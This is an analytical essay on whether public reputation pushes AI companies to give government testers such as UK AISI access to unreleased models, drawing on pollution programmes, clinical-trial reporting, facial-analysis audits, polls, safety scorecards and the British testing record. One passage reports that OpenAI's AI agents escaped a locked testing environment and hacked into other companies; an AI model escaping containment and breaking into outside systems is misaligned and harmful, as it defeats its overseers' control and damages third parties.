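The US chemical industry's trade association created a more demanding scheme, Responsible Care, in 1989. The industry's reputation had declined sharply after several disasters, especially the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A board member described the scheme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members of the association had to adopt more than 100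 management practices, but they set their own environmental targets and assessed their own progress.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the scheme with data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Well-known companies and those that polluted more than was usual in their sector were more likely to be members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction while doing no better than non-members.

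King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not tell diligent members from idle ones. They also found that non-members began to improve faster after 1990, possibly because critics had turned their attention to them. If so, reputation did affect the firms that had not joined. Similarly, an AI company that has signed every commitment may face fewer questions about what it gives the testers than one that has signed none.

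The American nuclear industry's scheme had a better record. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute dealt with only a few companies, as AI testers do. But a government regulator could also close plants. The institute twice passed its assessment of a company to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

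In 2005 Responsible Care began requiring certification by outside auditors. King had argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful schemes rely on impartial checks as well as on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. But two studies covering 1996 to 2010 found that certification had no discernible effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) examined emissions at 821 plants, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined accidents at 1,136 facilities.

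One possible reason is that the scheme's codes covered how companies managed pollution but did not limit how much they emitted, so a plant could perhaps pass an audit without becoming any cleaner. Certification was also a check rather than a punishment, so these results do not show what effect sanctions would have had. They do suggest that having an auditor confirm that an AI company follows its own safety framework may add little if the framework requires little.

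Voluntary programmes often have weak goals. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reports that Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies and found disappointing environmental performance. Darnall said that some companies took credit for joining without following the goals, while companies outside the programmes sometimes set themselves harder ones. A review in Resources (2007) concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to argue for where the aim is a major change in behaviour.

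### When researchers withhold trial results

A rule in clinical research is closer to what AI testers want than pollution programmes are, because it requires people to hand over information rather than change how they operate. A 2007 US law requires the results of many drug and medical device trials to be posted on a public website, usually within a year of the trial finishing. The government can fine those responsible if they do not post them.

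DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined about 4,200 clinical trials whose results were due by law. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The government had not fined anyone. Meanwhile, their group at Oxford ran a public tracker that named the organisations with overdue trials, but the rate of reporting stopped improving within months of its launch. The tracker covered every trial under the law, so there was no comparison group, and reporting might have been worse without it. At the least, public naming did not make up for the lack of a credible threat of fines.

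A private reminder did get some overdue results posted. Maruani and colleagues (2014) emailed a randomly chosen group of people responsible for overdue trials to remind them of their legal duty to report. After six months, 24% of those trials had posted results, compared with 14% of the trials whose organisers got no email. Some of the missing results were therefore due to neglect rather than concealment. Neglect is less likely to explain non-cooperation in frontier AI, where a government request for an unreleased model would reach senior staff. The tracker would be easy to copy, but it depended on a law that fixed what each organisation had to report and when. An AI tracker would need dated public requests instead.

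### A public audit of facial-analysis software

The closest precedent in AI concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In early 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of such products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. All three products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test later in 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

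By then all three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's software still misclassified about 31% of these women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. No law had required the improvements, so this is better evidence that reputation can change companies' behaviour than anything in the pollution research.

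The comparison still covers only five companies. The first round did not test Amazon or Kairos, so their software might also have been improving. The named companies also had a commercial reason to act, since a more accurate product is easier to sell. Amazon disputed the findings at first. It suspended police use of its facial recognition software in June 2020, but this was during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the decision cannot be credited to the audit alone.

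The auditors also did not need the companies' cooperation, because they used the products as any customer could and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. The audit therefore supports the idea that publicity can make an AI company fix a flaw that outsiders can measure, but it does not show that publicity can make a company hand over a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

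### The conditions under which publicity worked

The successes have several conditions in common, and government testing of frontier models meets only some of them.

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | Government testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure the behaviour | Inspectors counted violations, and auditors counted errors. Responsible Care members graded themselves. | The testers know what access they had, but the public may not. |
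| The publicity names individual companies | OSHA and the facial-analysis auditors named offenders. Responsible Care made its members look alike. | There are few developers, so naming is easy, but it may cost the testers goodwill. |
| Somebody can act on the news | Press releases improved safety where unions were strong and not where they were weak. | This depends on how much staff, customers and investors care. |
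| The measurement is repeated in the same form | The pollution figures came out every year, and a second audit recorded which software had improved. | Companies release models often, so testers could publish the same facts each time. |
| The company can put things right at a bearable cost | Three software companies updated their products within months. | A few days' access is cheap. Long tests that delay a launch are not. |
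| A legal power stands behind the publicity | OSHA could fine employers, and the nuclear regulator could close plants. | British and American testers cannot compel access. |

The evidence for these conditions varies in strength. Johnson measured the role of unions within a single programme by comparing places that differed in union strength. The evidence for most of the other conditions is weaker because it comes from comparing whole programmes, which also differed in industry, decade and the harm at stake.

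Legal power is the hardest condition to judge, because it was present in most of the successes and in one of the failures. In that failure, the law required researchers to report clinical trials or face fines, but many ignored it and the government did not impose the fines. Only the facial-analysis audit succeeded without legal power, and its auditors did not need the companies' permission.

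## Whether the public, employees, customers and investors apply pressure

Press releases about unsafe workplaces had little effect where unions were weak. Four groups might take the place of unions in putting pressure on an AI company that turns away government testers. Voters could press politicians to act, employees could leave, customers could switch to a rival and investors could sell. Evidence of what these groups think is much easier to find than cases in which they acted.

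### The public

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that someone other than the developer should check AI models. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 survey of adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. Three polls from 2026 also support this finding: *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group; Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026); and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) summarises the Quinnipiac poll.

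| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025, US adults | Who should test AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Do you support or oppose government safety testing of AI models? | Support 59%, oppose 23%, not sure 18% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Should review before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
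| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | Do you support requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 11% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Do you support independent safety standards even if they slow development? | Support 86% |

Support is weaker when the tester is the government. Gallup's respondents could choose more than one kind of tester, and they still chose independent experts more often than the government, by 24 percentage points. Part of the gap between the two June polls comes from wording. The AI Policy Institute's question, unlike Verasight's, first told people that critics feared too much government influence over private companies, and it let them answer "not sure". Even so, a company could probably satisfy much of the public by hiring an outside firm, without giving a government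 tester access.

Most respondents also want compulsory testing. Only 22% of the AI Policy Institute's sample preferred the voluntary system the United States had, and 80% of Verasight's sample would let the federal government block a risky model. These answers are better evidence that companies face a threat of regulation than that refusing a test would hurt their reputations, because someone who wants a law may not punish a company for declining a request.

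AI also ranks far below other issues. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% of voters named AI as one of the two most important issues facing the country, while 45% named the cost of living. More people pick AI when they can choose many issues. In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults that October, 35% said AI was among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes.

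Even people who care about AI may not be thinking about testing. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans hold this view, but a Minnesota truck driver they interviewed worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Others object to data centres, an issue that 30% of respondents in a Gallup poll called extremely important to their vote.

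Senior congressional staff seem to know that AI ranks low among voters' concerns. In April 2026, only 6% of those surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in that year's elections. Legislators can still act on an issue that few voters rank first, as a group of British legislators did when they wrote to Google DeepMind about its safety promises.

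Support in a poll puts pressure on a company only if people notice that it has refused testing and then vote, buy or work differently because of it. Few would notice, since a chatbot looks the same to its users whether or not a government has tested it. Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge whether a particular model was safe, the US government or its developer, Anthropic. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In the formula for the company's decision, *p* is therefore likely to be low for the general public, however strongly people feel about AI. All these polls are also American, so they are weak evidence of the pressure a company would face for refusing the British testers.

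### Employees

Staff are more likely than the public to know about a refusal, because some of them would have to arrange the testers' access. But they may not be free to talk about it. The AI Policy Institute told voters that non-disclosure agreements currently prevent many AI employees from speaking out, and asked about a Senate bill to protect those who report safety risks to the government. Sixty-nine percent supported the bill.

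On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026).

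The letter is weak evidence that staff put pressure on their employers. The signatories addressed the government and mainly asked for a way to slow AI down, not for testers to get access to models. Some of them also ran the companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's response that the world may at some point need to pace the advance of AI. The company hoped to contribute to government-led work on how to do so. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October, leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Several had signed the September accord with President Trump.

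The letter may have encouraged these steps, but an alarming incident had come first. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said AI development might have to be paced. None of this gave government testers access to an unreleased model. Anthropic withheld one from UK AISI that September, although Amodei had signed the letter in July.

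In an earlier letter, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI directly urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the same time.

Employees who sign a letter alongside a thousand colleagues also give up much less than those who resign. The State of AI describes a researcher named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and then quit. Coxon thought the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. A company that recruits people this way has something to lose if its reputation declines. But this was one departure, and Coxon was objecting to the race between companies, which government testing would not end. Staff leaving, or turning down jobs,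 because a company refused outside testers would be much stronger evidence of employee pressure for testing.

### Customers

The best-measured case of customers switching AI products began with a dispute over military use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost its contract on 27 February 2026. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day.

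On the Saturday, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app use. From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775% on the Saturday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Claude overtook ChatGPT that day to become the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

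These figures show that some customers will act on a company's conduct within a day, but not how many did, because Sensor Tower gave percentages instead of numbers of users. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. People who delete an app may keep paying for a subscription or reinstall the app later, and many who downloaded Claude may just have been curious about a company in the news. App data also leave out businesses that buy AI under contract. Axios noted at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

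Customers could also easily understand that one company had turned down the military and its main rival had accepted. Anyone could switch between the two in a few minutes. A company's refusal to let a testing body disable a model's safeguards would be much harder to explain to customers.

A testing body cannot count on customers to take its side, because these customers rewarded a company for defying its government. People who left ChatGPT because OpenAI was working with the Pentagon might not mind if a company also kept government testers out, and the company could say that it was protecting its users from the state. That claim would be harder to defend if the testers were checking whether a model helps with biological weapons.

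General distrust of AI also doesn't seem to keep people from using it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that use of AI had increased significantly over the past year while trust in it remained low.

### Investors

Investors could punish a company for refusing safety testing by paying less for its shares or voting against its managers. Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public in 2026 gave investors a reason to examine how it handled safety, but some early commentary treated its safety mission as a possible drawback. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a wider mission, in its case the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this obligation might lead some investors to pay less for the stock, which would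 penalise the company for its commitment to safety.

PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the company filed its prospectus, and expected the filing to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5. Its open questions were about control, such as whether the founders would hold shares with extra votes. These questions matter to investors regardless of whether a government tests the company's models.

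A prospectus should reveal more about what managers fear than their speeches do. The State of AI points out that Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of AI had long helped to distinguish it from its rivals, whereas a company is legally liable for the risks it describes to potential investors in a prospectus. If a company listed losing its reputation for safety as a risk, it would be telling investors that the loss could hurt its business. But these lists include remote risks as well as likely ones and seldom estimate the financial damage, so a testing body could not use them to work out how much refusing a test would cost the company.

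Shareholders who disapproved of a refusal would also have little power to reverse it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that most of Anthropic's board is elected by a trust whose trustees cannot directly hold company stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Shareholders in listed companies can propose resolutions on AI safety, but the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes and can usually defeat them. The research on climate votes also gives reason to doubt that shareholder pressure changes what companies do.

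Anthropic's share sale offers a rough test of whether investors mind a refusal. In November 2026, two months after withholding a model from UK AISI, the company raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Investors might have paid even more if Anthropic had given UK AISI access, but the refusal clearly did not deter them.

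## How companies score on disclosure and on kept promises

Few customers, employees or investors will read long model cards. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have read them on their behalf, turned companies' promises into checklists and published the scores. These are the closest thing in AI to the pollution figures published for American factories, except that the researchers rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose.

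### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. For the commitment on sharing information, for example, they checked whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with governments, whether it belongs to a forum on safety standards, and whether that forum passes on information about risks. A company earned a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the excerpt described.

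Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a small gap between two companies may reflect one such judgement.

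Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI). Some points were easy to earn. Four indicators concern watermarks for audio and images, and companies whose models produce neither usually got all four points. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. A company that made only text models could therefore collect five of the 30 points just by joining the consortium. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations.

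Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Wang and colleagues counted only non-public information, so selling AI to government agencies or testifying to Congress did not count. Meta said it had met the commitment by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers disagreed because that material was public. Eight companies earned the point for using outside red-teamers, compared with two for sharing information with government.

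The figure of two out of 16 understates how common cooperation was among the developers of frontier models, the systems a testing body most wants to see. The 16 include companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which do not build them. Among the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, the figure was two. The other four may also have shared information privately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the White House text did not require companies to say so, but reply that companies made these promises in public and could reveal more about how they keep them without harming their business or security.

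The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Forum members averaged 74%, and all the other companies 41%. These two comparisons are almost the same, because the first seven signatories were the six forum members and Inflection. Neither shows that signing early or joining the forum made companies behave better. Inflection also signed in July and scored only 37%, but this is weak evidence against an effect of signing early, because Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

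A more likely explanation, which Wang and colleagues suspect, is that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House drafted the text with these companies' models in mind, and some of its demands, such as protecting model weights, made little sense for companies that build few models. The forum has since published guidance on safety frameworks, which may have helped its members score well, but the study cannot show how much of their score comes from the guidance and how much from the kind of company that joins.

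Measuring the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and did so once. They recommend that companies making future commitments report after six months on what they have done, partly to show whether the promise led them to change anything.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. This promise is much easier to check, since it depends only on whether a framework was published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories and listed six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung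 appear in neither group. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The promise can explain at most nine of the 12 frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit. The other nine are fairly good evidence that a public promise with a deadline can get companies to publish a document. They all appeared before September 2025, when California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies still faced the threat of regulation, though, because the European Union's AI Act had become law in 2024. California's law took effect in January 2026, as Zhang and colleagues note, so publication by large American developers no longer tests the effect of reputation alone.

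Stelling and colleagues judged what the 12 frameworks commit companies to do using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion asks whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

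Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most kept discretion over major decisions, such as whether to pause development.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and point out that the other industries had decades to develop their practices. To show that companies could already do better, they calculate that a company that copied the highest-scoring provisions for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most signatories therefore did the part of the promise that outsiders could easily check, but wrote frameworks that left them a lot of freedom.

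### The transparency index, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to a repeated measurement of companies under public scrutiny. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators that cover topics such as training data, computing power, risks and customers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was the first edition. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) followed about half a year later, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

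| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | All 14 companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

The 21-point rise in 2024 is encouraging for supporters of informal pressure. The indicators were the same as in 2023, and no law required companies to answer. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years published something new. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* says that the index and other interventions drove improvement.

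Part of the rise came from the change in method. In 2023 the researchers had to find the answers themselves, whereas in 2024 companies answered each question directly. Some of the new answers were easy to give. Several companies, for instance, earned points by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data.

The later fall is even harder to interpret. For 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made several stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the average was still four points above its 2023 level, but that comparison means little with so many new indicators.

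Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. A harder test would not by itself explain such different drops. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted submitted a report, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Microsoft submitted a report in 2024 but declined in 2025 and received no score. The researchers scored six of the companies that submitted nothing and left out the other ten, so a company could avoid a bad score by refusing to submit a report.

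The five Frontier Model Forum members included in the 2025 edition all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public scoring can stop well-known companies from falling far behind each other without pushing any of them to be very open. It did not stop every company from falling behind, since xAI and Midjourney scored just 14. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and their openness may owe more to what those customers want than to public criticism.

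The best evidence that the index itself changed anything comes from the researchers' exchange with companies in August and September 2025, a few months before the latest scores came out. The researchers sent all 13 companies a draft and invited replies. Companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. The companies and questions stayed the same, so almost all of the increase came from the exchange. Part of the increase reflected new disclosure, and part came only from companies pointing out information the researchers had missed.

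The security of model weights is an example of new disclosure. Wang and colleagues had reported that 11 of 16 companies earned no points for it. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies described how they prevented theft, and attributed the improvement partly to disclosures that the index had prompted. The two groups of companies differ, but the result suggests that asking companies a specific question and publishing their scores can get them to answer. Describing security measures is still a much smaller concession than giving government testers access to an unreleased model.

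### Who tests the models before release

The most recent scores that cover outside testing come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In July 2026 it published grades that seven outside experts gave nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

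One indicator covers testing by outsiders before release. The institute assessed each company's leading model using published documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Company and model | Government testers named | Other outside testers named | Most open access described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | None | Unreleased versions, with the model's full written reasoning |
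| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AISI and CAISI | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and individual red-teamers | A version without trained refusals or filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Safety filters off |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | A version without trained refusals or filters |
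| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | None | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None; it told the institute it had commissioned no such testing | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral | None | None | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies the index credited with a government tester, as in the White House study 18 months earlier. But by May 2026, The Next Web had counted five companies that allowed American government testing, and Sandle reported that August that Google was among those giving models to the British government's testers. The index therefore left out cooperation that companies had not described for the model being scored. A lack of public information about testers was also an issue in the 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

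If companies admitted government testers mainly to improve their reputations, they should be eager to advertise it. The missing names suggest that some companies expect little credit from the public, or that they and the testers prefer confidentiality. Meta named eight private firms and no government body. Private testing may be enough for Meta's reputation, since Americans polled by Gallup preferred independent experts to government as testers.

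But private testers often depend on the company for money. The Future of Life Institute criticises paid testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for this reason, although both companies say payment never depends on the results. OpenAI reported no financial ties to UK AISI or CAISI. None of the nine companies disclosed that independent experts had checked its own safety evaluations, so readers had to trust the company's account of them.

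Outside testing that finishes before a model's public release may still finish after the company's staff have begun using it widely. OpenAI told the institute that this had happened, while Meta said its outside tests were complete before broad internal use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said their longest period of continuous outside access was between two and three weeks, but neither said that a government tester had received it.

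### High scores and actual conduct

A company can score reasonably well for its written commitments and then break them. xAI's framework committed it to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A draft of the framework had also set limits for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking at its release, and the final framework, published in August, dropped them. xAI still scored 16% in the framework study, the same as Nvidia and twice as much as Cohere, because the researchers graded only the text.

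Stelling and colleagues accept that they may overrate companies that promise much and do little, and underrate those that do more than they publish. But they argue that their criteria cover things a company should put in writing, so a low score at least means outsiders have little reason for confidence. They say only independent audits could distinguish good conduct from good documentation. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

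Companies can also learn what the graders want. G42, an Emirati company, came third in the framework study with 24%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. The advice may have made the framework better, but it would also have helped G42 meet the criteria. The Future of Life Institute counts answering its survey as one of its 37 indicators. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called the participation of five leading companies a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not.

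A company's standing also varies from one scorecard to another, which makes it harder for any single score to damage the company. IBM earned 95 out of 100 for transparency but only 53% on the White House commitments. OpenAI came first on those commitments, but in 2025 it ranked fifth of the six companies that had appeared in every edition of the transparency index. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute put it well behind. These results don't contradict each other, because the researchers measured different things, but a customer would struggle to combine them into one opinion of a company, and a company can advertise its best score.

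Low grades have not stopped companies from weakening or withdrawing promises. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. These companies rewrote their public promises rather than break them, which is supposed to damage a company's reputation, and Anthropic still ranked first.

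None of these projects can show how companies would have behaved without a score. The researchers choose the most prominent developers, so the companies they leave out are too different to serve as a comparison. They also have nothing like OSHA's threshold for press releases, which gave Johnson a comparison group. The transparency researchers could create a similar comparison when they next send out draft scores, by asking each company about a random half of the indicators on which it scored zero. If companies then disclosed more on that half than on the other, the questions would almost certainly have caused the difference.

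## Britain: access to models without legal powers, 2023 to 2026

Scorecards grade what companies publish, but they can't show how a company responds when a government asks for access to a model and someone objects to the company's answer. Britain has the longest record of such requests. Between November 2023 and December 2026, governments under three prime ministers asked companies for access to unreleased models, and none had the legal power to require it.

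### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between AI companies and like-minded governments to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are ..." (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The new testing institute, UK AISI, was to be ready in time to assess the models due out in 2024.

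The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies "recognised the importance of" collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The text calls for tests for dangerous abilities both before and after deployment, but it does not oblige any company to hand over a model. It also does not specify how long testers would have a model or what a company must do about the findings. It gives the main role in outside testing to the government of the country where a model is developed, with other governments helping "as appropriate". For most of these companies, that country is the United States.

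The government described the deal in stronger terms than the text supports. Its press release quoted Sunak calling it a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* listed an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing" among the summit's results, but UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

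The companies may have promised more in private. Sunak's remark about deeper access was fairly specific, and the companies do not seem to have contradicted it in public. But Sunak had an interest in presenting the summit as a success, and the companies had little to gain by embarrassing a prime minister they would deal with again. No fuller text of the agreement has become public, so critics who accuse a company of breaking the spirit of Bletchley can't point to a clause that it broke.

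The pressure at this stage was mild. Sunak offered the companies a prominent place at a world summit and then praised them for cooperating. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* quotes him saying that the government had the cooperation it needed "so far", but that "binding requirements will likely be necessary". Because Sunak had also hinted at legislation, even the friendliest moment in the British case does not isolate the effect of reputation.

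### The first requests, February to June 2024

The disagreement about terms became public within three months. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if UK AISI found a fault. They also urged the institute to work faster. People close to the companies pointed out that no law required them to change or delay a product because of the tests.

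The government responded by repeating its own version of the promise. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote on LinkedIn that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". A government spokesperson called access before release "one of the key agreements companies signed up to" and said the government would expect companies to deal with any risks before launch. In the same week, the government said more about its plans for "future binding requirements", so officials were pressing the companies with both their public promise and the prospect of a law. Both sides said testing was under way, so the companies were objecting to the conditions rather than refusing outright.

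In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given UK AISI access to their models before release. Four people close to the matter said OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without giving it access. Anthropic had launched its Claude 3 models in March without a British test. Google DeepMind, based in London, was the exception.

Two executives gave reasons on the record. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He added that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

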